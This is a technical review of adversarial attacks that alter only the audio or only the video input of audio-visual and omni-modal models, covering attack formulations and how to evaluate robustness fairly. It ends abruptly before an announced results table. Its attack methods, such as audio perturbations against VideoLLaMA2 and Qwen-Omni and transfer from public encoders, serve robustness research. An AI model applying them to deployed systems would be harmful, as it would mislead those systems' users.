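# Do pretrained audio-visual and omni-modal models withstand adversarial changes to the sound or the picture alone?

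## Three ways of combining sound and picture, and what an attack on one of them means

Audio-visual models are neural networks that take sound and pictures together and return one result, such as the name of an event, a transcript of speech or an answer to a question. The sound and the pictures are each called a *stream*. Some of these networks learn a single task from labelled examples. Others are pretrained, which means their developers first train them on large, general collections of data and then adapt them to particular tasks. Pretrained models combine the streams in three main ways. Some mix them inside one encoder, a network that turns raw input into vectors of numbers. Some keep a separate encoder for each stream and align the outputs in a common vector space. Others pass both streams to a language model.

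An *adversarial perturbation* is a change to a network's input, usually a small one, that an attacker computes to make the output wrong. In a *single-stream perturbation*, the attacker changes only the sound or only the video. For example, an attacker might add faint noise to the soundtrack of a clip of a barking dog and leave the video unchanged. A person would still recognise the dog, but a model may not, depending largely on where in the network the altered sound is combined with the unaltered picture. Attackers may well have access to the sound alone. *SoundBreak* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) lists compromised microphones, nearby loudspeakers and transmission channels as possible routes, though its own experiments alter audio files digitally.

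### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write $x_a$ for the audio waveform, $x_v$ for the video and $y$ for the correct label, here "dog". The loss $L$ is the number that training makes small, and it grows as the model's output moves away from $y$. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ to the sound that makes the loss as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x_a+\delta,\; x_v,\; y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

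The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single audio sample, and $\varepsilon$ is the *perturbation budget*. *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?* (Tian and Xu, 2021) gives each stream its own budget, so in a single-stream attack the other stream's budget is zero. The budget is a proxy for the requirement that a listener notice nothing, which *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes in its definition of an adversarial attack. However, a small $\varepsilon$ doesn't guarantee that the noise is hard to hear. The formula describes an *untargeted* attack, which succeeds with any wrong answer. In a *targeted* attack, the attacker picks a specific wrong answer, such as "siren", and minimises the loss for that answer.

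The usual way to solve the problem is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test for image classifiers, and it carries over to sound with a change of symbols:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(\delta^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_{\delta} L(x_a+\delta^{t},\, x_v,\, y)\big)$$

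The gradient $\nabla_\delta L$ has one number for each audio sample, and its sign gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, $\alpha$ is the step length, and the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ clips each sample's total change to at most $\varepsilon$ in either direction. A ten-second clip at 16,000 samples per second has 160,000 samples. With a budget of 0.002 and steps of 0.0005, a sample that moves upward at every step reaches the limit after four steps and stays there. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of length $\varepsilon$. Hussain and colleagues omit the sign function and step along the gradient itself, with the same clipping.

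The gradient runs through the whole model with the dog's picture in place, so the optimiser fits the noise to both the picture and the sound. The attack therefore already accounts for any help the model gets from the video.

Mądry and colleagues tested the strength of PGD by starting it from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which they took as evidence that no other method using only gradients would do much better. This evidence is empirical and comes from small image classifiers, so PGD may still miss a stronger perturbation. A model's accuracy under any particular attack is therefore an upper bound on its accuracy under the worst perturbation within the budget.

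### What the attacker knows, and how often the noise changes

A *white-box* attacker can compute gradients through the target model. A *black-box* attacker cannot, and has to either query the model many times or optimise the perturbation on a *surrogate model* and hope that it *transfers*, meaning that it also works on the target. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) adds a grey-box case between the two, in which the attacker has one component, such as a public encoder, but not the rest.

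With only the encoder in hand, the attacker can still mount an *encoder-space attack*. Hussain and colleagues run one by minimising the cosine similarity between the audio encoder's output for the altered sound and its output for the original:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \frac{f_a(x_a+\delta)\cdot f_a(x_a)}{\|f_a(x_a+\delta)\|\,\|f_a(x_a)\|}$$

This formula includes neither a label nor the video, so the attacker need not know that the clip shows a dog or what question a user will ask about it. However, the optimiser gets no information about what the picture contributes later in the model.

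Attacks also differ in how many inputs one perturbation has to serve. A per-input attack solves the maximisation afresh for each clip. A *universal perturbation* is one fixed $\delta$ for all of them, an idea from image classification: *Universal adversarial perturbations (2016)* computed such a pattern from 10,000 training images and reported that it changed a classifier's label on more than nine in ten images that had played no part in computing it. Hussain and colleagues likewise learn one shared noise and add it to every soundtrack, whether it holds a dog, a violin or a conversation. An attacker could prepare it before the recording exists. At an equal budget, though, it can never do more damage than the best per-input noise, as measured by the loss:

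$$\max_{\delta}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_a^i+\delta,\,x_v^i,\,y^i)\;\le\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{\delta_i} L(x_a^i+\delta_i,\,x_v^i,\,y^i)$$

A model that withstands a universal perturbation may still fail against a per-input one, so a comparison of two models means little if one was tested on universal perturbations and the other on per-input ones.

Most research on such attacks concerns pictures. Jain and colleagues tabulate results for 65 works on attacks and vulnerabilities, of which 58 involve images or video and nine involve audio.

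### Where the streams meet

A *task-specific fusion network* is the simplest design and the natural baseline. Tian and Xu's takes a waveform and a video frame. A convolutional network turns the sound into a feature vector $f_a$, and a ResNet (a common image network) turns the frame into a vector $f_v$ of the same length. A fusion step then combines the two vectors by concatenating or adding them, and a final layer maps the result to a score for each event class. They trained the network on up to 9,309 labelled clips of 27 kinds of human activity.

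With the vectors joined end to end, the score for class $k$ splits into a part for each stream:

$$s_k = w^a_k\cdot f_a + w^v_k\cdot f_v + b_k$$

Suppose the picture's part favours "dog" over "siren" by five points. Changing the sound cannot alter that margin, but the attack succeeds once the sound's part favours "siren" by more than five points, and nothing in this layer limits how large the sound's part can get.

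*Self-supervised audio-visual encoders* learn from video without labels and mix the streams earlier, inside a transformer. A transformer processes its input as a sequence of vectors, or tokens, and its attention layers recompute each token as a weighted mixture of the others. CAV-MAE, from Gong, Rouditchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Audio-Visual Masked Autoencoder*, cuts the spectrogram of a ten-second soundtrack (a map of sound energy over time and frequency) into 512 patches and a video frame into 196. Each set passes through its own 11-layer transformer, and then both enter a single joint layer. In training, the developers hide 75 per cent of the patches in each stream, and the network has to reconstruct them from what remains. A second, contrastive objective rewards the network when a video's vector lies closer to its own soundtrack's vector than to those of other clips:

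$$\mathcal{L}_c = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{i,i}/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(s_{i,k}/\tau)}$$

Here $s_{i,k}$ is the similarity between video $i$ and soundtrack $k$ in a batch of $N$ clips, and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates similarity scores. *CAV-MAE Sync (2025)* keeps the layout but cuts the sound into shorter pieces that match individual frames.

In the dog clip, the attack doesn't affect the picture's tokens in their own eleven layers. In the joint layer they mix with the tokens of the altered sound, so the patch that shows the dog's head has a different representation than it would with the clean soundtrack. The contributions of sound and picture are therefore no longer neatly separated, as they were in the fusion network's scores.

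AV-HuBERT, the other well-known encoder of this kind, handles only speech. It takes a cropped video of a speaker's lips and the sound of the voice, so an attack on either one alters what a talking face appears to say. In *Learning Audio-Visual Speech Representation by Masked Multimodal Cluster Prediction*, Shi, Hsu and colleagues (2022) pass the sound through one linear layer and the lip video through a small image network, join the two feature vectors frame by frame, and feed the result to a transformer of 12 or 24 layers. An altered soundtrack can therefore affect how the model processes the picture over far more layers than in CAV-MAE, which has a single joint layer. Training hides the sound or video of some frames, and the model predicts which cluster of similar speech frames each belongs to. The first clusters come from standard acoustic features and the later ones from the model's own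 features. Developers then fine-tune the encoder on transcribed speech.

A *joint embedding model* keeps the streams separate. *ImageBind (2023)* has a separate encoder for each of six types of input. *From Latent to Engine Manifolds (2024)* describes the audio branch, which converts the sound to a spectrogram, processes the spectrogram as an image, and projects the result to a vector of the same length as those from the other branches. A contrastive loss pulls the vectors of matching items together. The developers trained the model on pairs of image and text and pairs of image and sound, but not on pairs of sound and text. Sounds still ended up near the right texts because both had been aligned with images.

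In such a model, an attack on the barking moves the sound's vector away from the text "a dog barks" and leaves the picture's vector unchanged. Whether the clean picture helps depends on the system built on the model. A search engine that looks up sounds by their vectors does not use the picture. A classifier that adds the two vectors combines sound and picture the way the fusion network does, but with better features.

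*Omni-modal models* end with a language model. In the general scheme that Jain and colleagues describe, an encoder processes each stream, a fusion step combines the encoders' outputs, and a decoder generates the answer. In VideoLLaMA2, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni, the three systems that Hussain and colleagues attack, the sound and the video become tokens in one sequence with the words of the user's question, and the attention layers (28 in VideoLLaMA2) process them all together. Unlike in the other designs, the meaning of a wrong answer also depends on the question. If an attack changes only the sound, a model asked which animal is in the clip can still find the answer in the picture. If it is asked whether the dog is barking or growling, the picture helps very little, so a wrong answer is much weaker evidence of how well the model uses the picture.

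### Why pretraining might help

If only the sound is wrong, the picture still contains the right answer. A fusion network trained on a few thousand labelled clips may never learn how much of the sound it could infer from the picture. AV-HuBERT, by contrast, was pretrained on 1,759 hours of speech video, and CAV-MAE's objectives directly reward the network for relating sound to picture.

There is evidence that this helps under ordinary noise. Shi, Hsu and Mohamed (2022), in *Robust Self-Supervised Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, mixed babble, music, natural sounds and other people's speech into recordings at five loudness levels and measured the word error rate, roughly the share of words that come out wrong. With 433 hours of transcribed speech for training, an audio-visual network without pretraining got 14.8 per cent wrong on average. Pretraining on clean sound reduced this to 6.9 per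 cent, and pretraining on noisy sound to 5.8. Without the picture, the best of these models got 25.8 per cent wrong. The noise was not adversarial, because nobody had chosen it to defeat the network.

AV-HuBERT's pretraining also includes practice with a missing stream. This is *modality dropout*. With probability $p_m$ the transformer receives both feature vectors, and otherwise the training procedure replaces one of them with zeros for the whole sequence:

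$$f^{av}_t = \begin{cases} \mathrm{concat}(f^a_t, f^v_t) & \text{with probability } p_m\\ \mathrm{concat}(f^a_t, 0) & \text{with probability } (1-p_m)\,p_a\\ \mathrm{concat}(0, f^v_t) & \text{with probability } (1-p_m)(1-p_a)\end{cases}$$

A model with this training can work from lips alone. An attacked soundtrack, however, produces ordinary-looking features with the wrong content rather than a row of zeros, and nothing marks them as the ones to discard. Another part of the training is closer to an attack. To hide a stretch of the lip video, Shi and colleagues replace it with another stretch of the same video, so the network has to work out which frames are false before it can fill them in. They do this only to the picture, and with natural footage.

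### Why it might not

Mądry and colleagues observe that minimising the average loss over natural examples often fails to produce a robust model. Their remedy changes what training minimises. For each example, an inner attack first finds the worst perturbation in the allowed set $S$, and the weights $\theta$ then adjust to that:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

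The training objectives of AV-HuBERT, CAV-MAE and ImageBind are averages over natural, masked or noisy data, with no inner maximum. More data makes the average more exact but does not turn it into a worst case. Exposure to noise in training seems to make a large difference in the noisy-speech experiments. A smaller AV-HuBERT, pretrained on clean sound only and fine-tuned on 30 hours of clean speech, had an error rate of 28.2 per cent in noise. Adding noise in fine-tuning alone cut it to 13.1 per cent.

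Larger models also offer more places to attack. Hussain and colleagues optimise one audio perturbation against six quantities inside an omni-modal model, including the encoder's output, the attention on the video tokens and the probability of the correct answer. The fusion network has no attention between streams to disturb. In a shared embedding space, an attacker can also move an input's vector next to that of an unrelated concept, which Jain and colleagues discuss as an adversarial illusion. The altered bark would then sit beside the text "a siren" in every application that uses the space.

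Reusing published encoders may also make attacks easier. The developers of AV-HuBERT and CAV-MAE have published their weights, so anyone can compute gradients through these models, and CAV-MAE starts from the published weights of an image model. Jain and colleagues argue that systems inherit the adversarial weaknesses of the encoders they reuse, which would let an attacker prepare a perturbation on the public copy and apply it to a product whose other parts are secret. Fine-tuning may reduce this risk, since it can change every weight in the encoder, as it did in the noisy-speech experiments. Early results on transfer are mixed. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives (2025)* reports that clips made on conventional audio-visual networks, with both the sound and the picture altered, misled VideoLLaMA2 in 74 of 100 cases. Hussain and colleagues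 altered only the sound and found that little of the effect carried over from one omni-modal model to another.

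## Setting the budget, the controls and the yardstick

Finding out whether pretraining helps requires attacking both a pretrained model and a task-specific fusion network and comparing the damage. Almost any difference in how the tester runs the two attacks can look like a difference between the models.

### Holding the conditions equal

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advise testers to begin with a threat model, a written statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For the clip of the barking dog, it could specify that the attacker wants any wrong answer, can compute gradients through the whole model, knows which picture goes with the sound, and may change each audio sample by at most 0.002. Both models face the same attacker. White-box access to both is more informative than black-box access, because a model that withstands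 a white-box attacker also withstands a black-box one, and the reverse doesn't hold. If one model's weights are secret, the tester has to treat the other's as secret too.

Both models also need the same task and the same clips. *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-Scale Audio Visual Learning* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2022) reports attacks on the sound input of a fusion network, which joins audio and video features, on two datasets. On AudioSet, which has labels for 527 kinds of sound, mean average precision (a score from 0 to 1 that rewards ranking the right labels first) fell from 0.427 to 0.310. On Kinetics-Sounds, where the picture matters more, accuracy fell from 86.5 to 85.6 per cent. Testing a fusion network on AudioSet and a pretrained model on Kinetics-Sounds would therefore show a large gap that came mostly from the data.

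The number of test clips also affects how precisely accuracy can be measured. Tian and Xu test on 104 videos of instrument solos, so one video changes the accuracy by about one percentage point. A result near 50 per cent has a 95 per cent margin of error of about ten points either way from sampling alone. Their Kinetics-Sounds test set has 3,103 clips, which reduces the margin to less than two points.

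The pretrained model's task layer should be trained on the same labelled clips as the fusion network. The two models will still differ in size and architecture as well as pretraining, so it helps to add a third model that has the pretrained model's architecture but is trained on the labelled clips from random initial weights. Without this third model, an advantage for the pretrained model could come from its larger network alone. Shi and colleagues included a network of this kind in their tests of AV-HuBERT in noise.

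Equal attack strength is the hardest condition to meet. Li and colleagues use the same budget and number of steps in all their experiments, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 20 steps, but the same attack can differ in strength between models because a method that works well on one network may work poorly on another. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences, almost all of which had been tested by their developers with attacks meant to fit the defence. They broke all thirteen using only known techniques, and no single strategy would have been enough for every one. A pretrained encoder isn't a defence, but saying that it resists attacks better is the same kind of claim. To make attacks equally strong, the tester therefore has to tune the attack to each model until further effort stops helping.

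Several attacks on each model do better than one, provided the tester combines them clip by clip, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. A clip counts as lost if any attack in the set $\mathcal{A}$ succeeds on it:

$$A_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{k\in\mathcal{A}}\;\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(x_a^i+\delta_k^i,\,x_v^i)=y^i\big]$$

Here $\hat y$ is the model's answer, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If an attack on the task's loss defeats the model on 50 of 100 clips and an encoder-space attack defeats it on 40, with 25 clips in common, the model fails on 65 clips in total, and either attack alone would undercount these failures.

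Mistakes in this setup will probably make the pretrained model look more robust than it is. It is larger, so each attack step takes more compute, and its preprocessing code has more places where an unnoticed error can weaken the gradient. The tester should therefore spend the most effort attacking whichever model looks more robust.

### Counting successes, and checking the count

The *attack success rate* is the share of clips the model answers correctly when clean and wrongly under attack. Hussain and colleagues define it over the clean successes only:

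$$s=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(x_a^i,x_v^i)=y^i \;\wedge\; \hat y(x_a^i+\delta^i,x_v^i)\neq y^i\big]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(x_a^i,x_v^i)=y^i\big]}$$

Take an invented test of 1,000 clips. The model gets 800 right when clean, so its clean accuracy $c$ is 0.8. The attack turns 480 of these into errors, so $s$ is 480/800, or 0.6, and 320 clips stay correct. The other 200 clips were wrong from the start. The noise may push a few of them onto the right answer by accident, anywhere from none to all 200. Accuracy under attack, $A$, must therefore lie between two bounds:

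$$c(1-s)\;\le\; A\;\le\; c(1-s)+(1-c)$$

In the example, the bounds are 0.32 and 0.52. If a paper gives these values of $c$ and $s$ but reports an accuracy of 0.20 under attack, its figures are inconsistent. A likely cause is that the paper calculated its success rate as the share of all 1,000 clips whose answers flipped. In that case, 600 answers flipped and 200 stayed right, which gives an accuracy of 0.20.

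The check is quick to do on published numbers. On AVQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about videos, Hussain and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 0.956 for VideoLLaMA2 and a success rate of 89.12 per cent for their encoder-space attack. These figures imply an accuracy under attack between 0.104 and 0.148, and the paper reports 0.11. For the attack that suppresses attention to the video, it reports an accuracy drop of 0.036 without naming the benchmark beside the figure. That drop fits their benchmark of questions about musical performances, where clean accuracy is 0.807 and the success rate is 7.94 per cent, but not AVQA, where the reported success rate of 18.72 per cent implies a drop of at least 0.135.

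Attack success rates can mislead when two models differ in clean accuracy. Suppose the fusion network gets 500 of 1,000 clips right and loses 150 of them to the attack, a rate of 30 per cent. The pretrained model gets 900 right and loses 360, a rate of 40 per cent. The pretrained model has the worse rate but still gets 540 clips right, compared with 350 for the fusion network. The rates also cover different clips, and the 500 that the weaker model gets right are probably the easy ones. Testers can report accuracy next to the success rate and recompute the rate on the clips that both models get right before the attack.

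Li and colleagues use a related measure, the performance drop rate, which is the loss of performance divided by clean performance. When performance means accuracy, this rate equals $s$ if the noise never corrects a wrong answer, and is lower than $s$ otherwise.

Evaluations of models that generate text also need to report how many correct answers are marked wrong on a second run of the same clean clips. An answer can flip because an omni-modal model samples its words at random, or because a language model that grades free-text answers changes its verdict. If 3 per cent of correct answers flip on a second clean run, an attack success rate of 4 per cent is almost no evidence that the attack works.

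### Accuracy from the clean stream alone

The tester needs to know a model's *clean-stream accuracy*, the accuracy it reaches from the untouched stream alone, to judge how large a drop in accuracy is. When the attacker changes the sound, this is the accuracy the model would reach from the picture alone.

If accuracy under attack stays above this level, the damaged sound still helps. If it falls to this level, the sound has become useless, which is the most an attacker could achieve against a model that discarded bad streams perfectly. If it falls below this level, the altered sound has overridden correct evidence from the picture. If it falls below chance, the score from random guessing, the noise must be steering the model towards wrong answers, because destroying all the information in the input would only reduce accuracy to chance.

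Tian and Xu measured the reference level by training a separate network on pictures alone, which got 81.73 per cent of the instrument solos right. Their fusion network got 13.46 per cent right when PGD altered the sound but not the pictures.

A tester can also run the model under attack on the same clips with the soundtrack replaced by silence. This measures that particular model, but a network that was not trained on silent clips may handle silence badly for reasons unrelated to how well it processes the picture. The silent run then understates what the model could do with the picture alone. A classifier trained on the model's own visual features gives a fairer figure, and reporting both takes little extra work.

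The reference level also exposes models that look robust because they hardly use the attacked stream, and so lose little when it is attacked. On Kinetics-Sounds, Tian and Xu's picture-only network averaged 34.50 per cent accuracy over attacks on the sound, on the picture and on both, while their undefended fusion network averaged 23.61 per cent. They introduced a measure that adds clean accuracy to this average to penalise reliance on one stream, but the picture-only network still scored 4.55 points higher on the same data. A single summary score therefore doesn't solve the problem, but separate figures for each attacked stream do, if there is also evidence that the model gains from having both streams when they are clean.

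### Controls

Besides silence, unoptimised noise at the same level is a useful control because it shows how much of the damage comes from the optimisation. The simplest version changes each audio sample by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random, which gives at least as much energy as any perturbation within the budget. This noise spreads evenly over all frequencies, but optimised noise may not. Playing the optimised perturbation backwards keeps its energy and overall mix of frequencies but destroys its fit to the clip. If the reversed noise does nearly as much harm as the original, the model is mostly sensitive to that kind of noise.

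The third control is a mismatched soundtrack, such as an ordinary recording of a siren played over the picture of the dog. The recording is neither optimised nor kept within the budget, so any listener would notice it. This control shows how the model responds when a clear soundtrack and a clear picture disagree. It works only for questions that the picture can answer. If the question is what sound the dog makes, a clip with a siren on it has no correct answer.

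The invented figures below show how the controls change how a result should be interpreted. Both models choose among ten classes, so chance accuracy is 10 per cent.

| Input | Fusion network | Pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean sound and picture | 80% | 90% |
| Picture with silence | 60% | 75% |
| Picture with random noise at the budget | 78% | 89% |
| Picture with a mismatched soundtrack | 45% | 70% |
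| Picture with optimised noise | 25% | 50% |

Under attack the pretrained model leads by 25 points, but it already leads by 15 on silent clips. Much of its advantage may simply be better vision. To separate this from resistance to the attack, the tester can count how often the altered sound overrides a picture that was sufficient by itself:

$$o=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(0,x_v^i)=y^i \;\wedge\; \hat y(x_a^i+\delta^i,x_v^i)\neq y^i\big]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(0,x_v^i)=y^i\big]}$$

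The fusion network gets at least 35 of every 60 such clips wrong (58 per cent), and the pretrained model at least 25 of every 75 (33 per cent). If the true rates are close to these minimums, the pretrained model resists the attack better, and its lead isn't only due to better vision. Random noise lowers each model's score by at most two points, so the rest of the drop comes from optimisation.

### How loud the noise is

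The limit on each sample says little about how loud the perturbation is next to the recording. The usual measure is the scale-invariant signal-to-noise ratio, SI-SNR, which Le Roux, Wisdom and colleagues (2018), in *SDR*, call SI-SDR. Write $\tilde x_a = x_a+\delta$ for the altered sound:

$$\text{SI-SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\|\alpha x_a\|^2}{\|\tilde x_a-\alpha x_a\|^2},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\tilde x_a\cdot x_a}{\|x_a\|^2}$$

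The term $\alpha x_a$ is the part of the altered recording that is just a louder or quieter copy of the original. Everything left over counts as noise. Each step of 10 decibels multiplies the energy ratio by ten:

| SI-SNR | Energy of the original relative to the noise | Amplitude of the original relative to the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 1 | 1 |
| 10 dB | 10 | 3.2 |
| 20 dB | 100 | 10 |
| 30 dB | 1,000 | 32 |

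At −10 dB the noise carries ten times the energy of the original.

The scaling factor $\alpha$ keeps SI-SNR from changing with volume. The plain signal-to-noise ratio compares the altered recording directly with the original, so turning down the volume can raise the score. Le Roux and colleagues give the example of a signal mixed with unrelated noise of equal energy, which scores 0 dB. Halving the volume of the mixture raises the plain ratio to 3 dB, although the noise is as prominent as before. As they acknowledge, however, SI-SNR doesn't count a change of volume as an error. A perturbation that only made the dog quieter would have an infinite SI-SNR, so testers should also report the largest change to any sample.

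If a recording has a root-mean-square amplitude $R$ (a measure of loudness) and the perturbation sits at its limit $\varepsilon$ on every sample, SI-SNR is about $20\log_{10}(R/\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.002$, a clip with $R = 0.05$ has an SI-SNR of 28 dB, and a quiet clip with $R = 0.005$ only 8 dB. The same budget can therefore be faint in one clip and obvious in another, and an average over the test set hides the difference. In *Real-time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020), budgets of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 gave noise levels of −18.84, −23.27 and −33.96 dB (lower is quieter) and average attack success rates of 99.95, 98.40 and 83.82 per cent. Those noise levels apply to that study's recordings, so a tester with louder or quieter clips has to measure their own.

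SI-SNR is also only a proxy for what people hear. It pools the whole recording, so one short burst can skew the figure (*Voice Signal Processing for Machine Learning. The Case of Speaker Isolation*, 2024). In the experiments of *Distortion Audio Effects* (2022), the scores occasionally disagreed with the researchers' own judgement of the sound, so they added measures based on human hearing. One of these, PEAQ, grades a change from 0 (imperceptible) to −4 (very annoying). Hussain and colleagues supplement SI-SNR with LPIPS, an image similarity measure, applied to spectrograms. When the noise has to cross a room, its level differs between the loudspeaker and the microphone, and Cullen, Marchant and colleagues propose two forms of a ratio to distinguish them in *Room for Error* (2026). A listening test is still the best evidence for a claim that nobody would notice the noise.

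### Matching budgets across sound, pictures and spectrograms

Tian and Xu define separate budgets for sound and picture, but when they attack both streams they use the same number for each, 0.06 in one set of experiments. This does not make the two changes equal. On pixels that run from 0 to 1, 0.06 is about 15 of 255 brightness levels, nearly double the 8 that image researchers commonly allow. On a waveform that runs from −1 to 1, 0.06 is more than the average amplitude of the clip with $R = 0.05$, and noise at that limit would give the clip an SI-SNR of about −1.6 dB.

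No formula converts a change in brightness into an equivalent change in sound pressure. The principled way to match the two budgets is to raise each one until, say, half of viewers or listeners notice the change. Testers need this match only if they want to claim that one stream is weaker than the other. To compare a pretrained model with a fusion network, they can attack the sound of both at one audio budget and then the video of both at one video budget. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy over a range of budgets, which also prevents the result from depending on a single convenient value.

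The choice of norm can also bias the comparison. Li and colleagues limit the Euclidean norm $\|\delta\|_2$, the square root of the summed squared changes, so the attacker has a fixed total to share among all the inputs. Spread evenly over a ten-second waveform of 160,000 samples, a total of 0.1 allows only 0.00025 per sample. Under this rule, a model that takes sixteen video frames would face a smaller perturbation per pixel than a network that takes one. Under a per-pixel limit, the attacker could instead change sixteen times as many pixels at full strength. Defining the perturbation on the original media file, before either model selects its frames or resamples the sound, is fairer because both attackers can then change the same material.

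The meaning of $\varepsilon$ also depends on whether the attack changes the waveform or the spectrogram directly. Tian and Xu's network takes the waveform, while CAV-MAE and ImageBind convert it to a spectrogram first, and Li and colleagues' audio branch also takes spectrogram features. Spectrograms usually store the logarithm of the energy in each cell, so a change of 0.1 in the natural logarithm multiplies a cell's energy by about 1.1 (0.4 dB), whether the cell is loud or almost silent. A budget on the waveform instead permits the same absolute change everywhere, so an attacker can give a quiet cell many times its original energy.

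An altered spectrogram may also match no sound at all. Neighbouring columns come from overlapping stretches of the recording, so their values constrain one another, and an attacker who changes cells independently can violate those constraints. Converting the result into audio and back then produces a different spectrogram from the one that fooled the model. For both reasons, the tester should put the perturbation on the waveform for every model and carry the gradient back through the spectrogram computation:

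$$\nabla_{\delta}L = J_g(x_a+\delta)^{\top}\,\nabla_{z}L\,\big|_{z=g(x_a+\delta)}$$

Here $g$ turns the waveform into a spectrogram $z$, and $J_g$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$. Each step in $g$ (cutting the sound into windows, taking a Fourier transform, squaring, pooling frequencies and taking a logarithm) has usable derivatives, so the calculation is routine once the code is written.

### Signs of a weak attack

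A model's accuracy can stay high under attack because the model is robust or because the attack is weak. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on obstructing the attacker's gradients. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. They list five symptoms of obstructed gradients, none of which would appear under a strong enough attack. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) checks an image classifier for all five, and its figures show what passing results look like.

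| Symptom | Why a strong attack rules it out | Accuracy of the image classifier, which lacks the symptom |
|---|---|---|
| One step does more damage than many | Further steps should only increase the loss | 76.31% after one step, 43.65% after 20 |
| A black-box attack beats the white-box attack | A white-box attacker could use the same noise | 59.17% under noise from another model, 43.65% white-box |
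| A larger budget does no more damage | It allows everything the smaller one allows | 43.65%, 10.70%, 0.49% and 0% at 8, 16, 32 and 64 levels of 255 |
| Random noise succeeds where the gradient attack failed | The gradient attack should have found that noise or worse | No successes in 100 random tries on each image that survived |
| An unlimited budget leaves some answers right | The attacker could swap in an input from another class | 0% at 255 levels |

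The check with an unlimited budget has to be read differently when the attacker controls only one stream. They can swap the bark for a siren, but the picture still shows a dog, and a model that relies on the picture will still answer correctly. Accuracy that levels off near clean-stream accuracy is therefore compatible with a strong attack. Li and colleagues' audio attack on Kinetics-Sounds fits this pattern. It lowered accuracy by less than a point, but the same method applied to the video lowered accuracy to 6.6 per cent, so the general procedure worked. An unlimited attack on both streams should still bring accuracy to zero, and if it doesn't, the attack code is probably at fault.

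An attack also needs enough steps to converge. Carlini and colleagues advise doubling the number of steps and checking that success doesn't rise. For common image benchmarks, they find that white-box attacks usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but they cite a case that needed a million. Hussain and colleagues tested shared noise that lowers the probability of the correct answer on VideoLLaMA2. After 150 passes through the training clips, its success rate was 10.27 per cent. With a few thousand clips and much longer optimisation, the same objective exceeded 80 per cent. A comparison made at 150 passes could therefore have ranked two models by how quickly the optimiser progressed on each, rather than by their robustness. Hussain and colleagues also find that success doesn't rise steadily with the perturbation budget. This suggests a problem with the optimiser, since a larger budget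 still allows every perturbation that a smaller one does.

When gradients fail, the remedy depends on the cause. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three. Gradients can be missing or wrong because some step has no useful derivative, which happens in an audio model whose spectrogram code rounds numbers or runs in a separate library. The attacker then runs the real code forwards and substitutes a smooth approximation $\tilde g$ when computing gradients, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation. In the formula above, $J_{\tilde g}$ replaces $J_g$. Gradients can also be random, for instance when a model picks video frames by chance. Averaging over several draws $r_1,\dots,r_n$ of the randomness gives a stable direction:

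$$\nabla_\delta\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L_r(x_a+\delta,x_v,y)\big]\approx\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla_\delta L_{r_j}(x_a+\delta,x_v,y)$$

This method is called expectation over transformation. Finally, gradients can vanish or explode over a very long computation, in which case the attacker rewrites the problem in variables that avoid the long computation.

A model can pass every check in the table and still appear robust only because the attack was weak. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) found this in a defence that adds random noise inside the network. The defence showed none of the five symptoms, but failed once the attacker averaged over the randomness. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes a different failure, where one term of the attacker's loss dominates the gradient and pulls the search in a poor direction. The gradients look normal, and the remedy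 is to try other losses. Carlini and colleagues warn that their recommendations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound evaluation, and ask testers to think about why an attack might fail on their particular model.

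## The baseline: how networks trained to fuse sound and picture fare when one stream is attacked

Networks trained to fuse sound and picture for a single task lose most of their accuracy when an attacker alters either stream, provided the permitted change is large enough. Tian and Xu give the fullest set of measurements. Their audio network takes six seconds of sound at 11,025 samples per second, and their image network takes the clip's middle frame. They tested on the instrument solos in MIT-MUSIC, on Kinetics-Sounds, and on AVE, a collection of 4,143 videos showing 28 kinds of event, with 402 of the videos used for testing.

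They ran the fast gradient sign method, PGD with ten steps, and the momentum iterative method (MIM). MIM did the most damage. It works like PGD but carries over part of the earlier gradients at each step, which makes the search less likely to stall. The table gives accuracy in per cent under MIM with $\varepsilon = 0.06$ for each altered stream. The last two columns are for separate networks that each take only one stream, unaltered.

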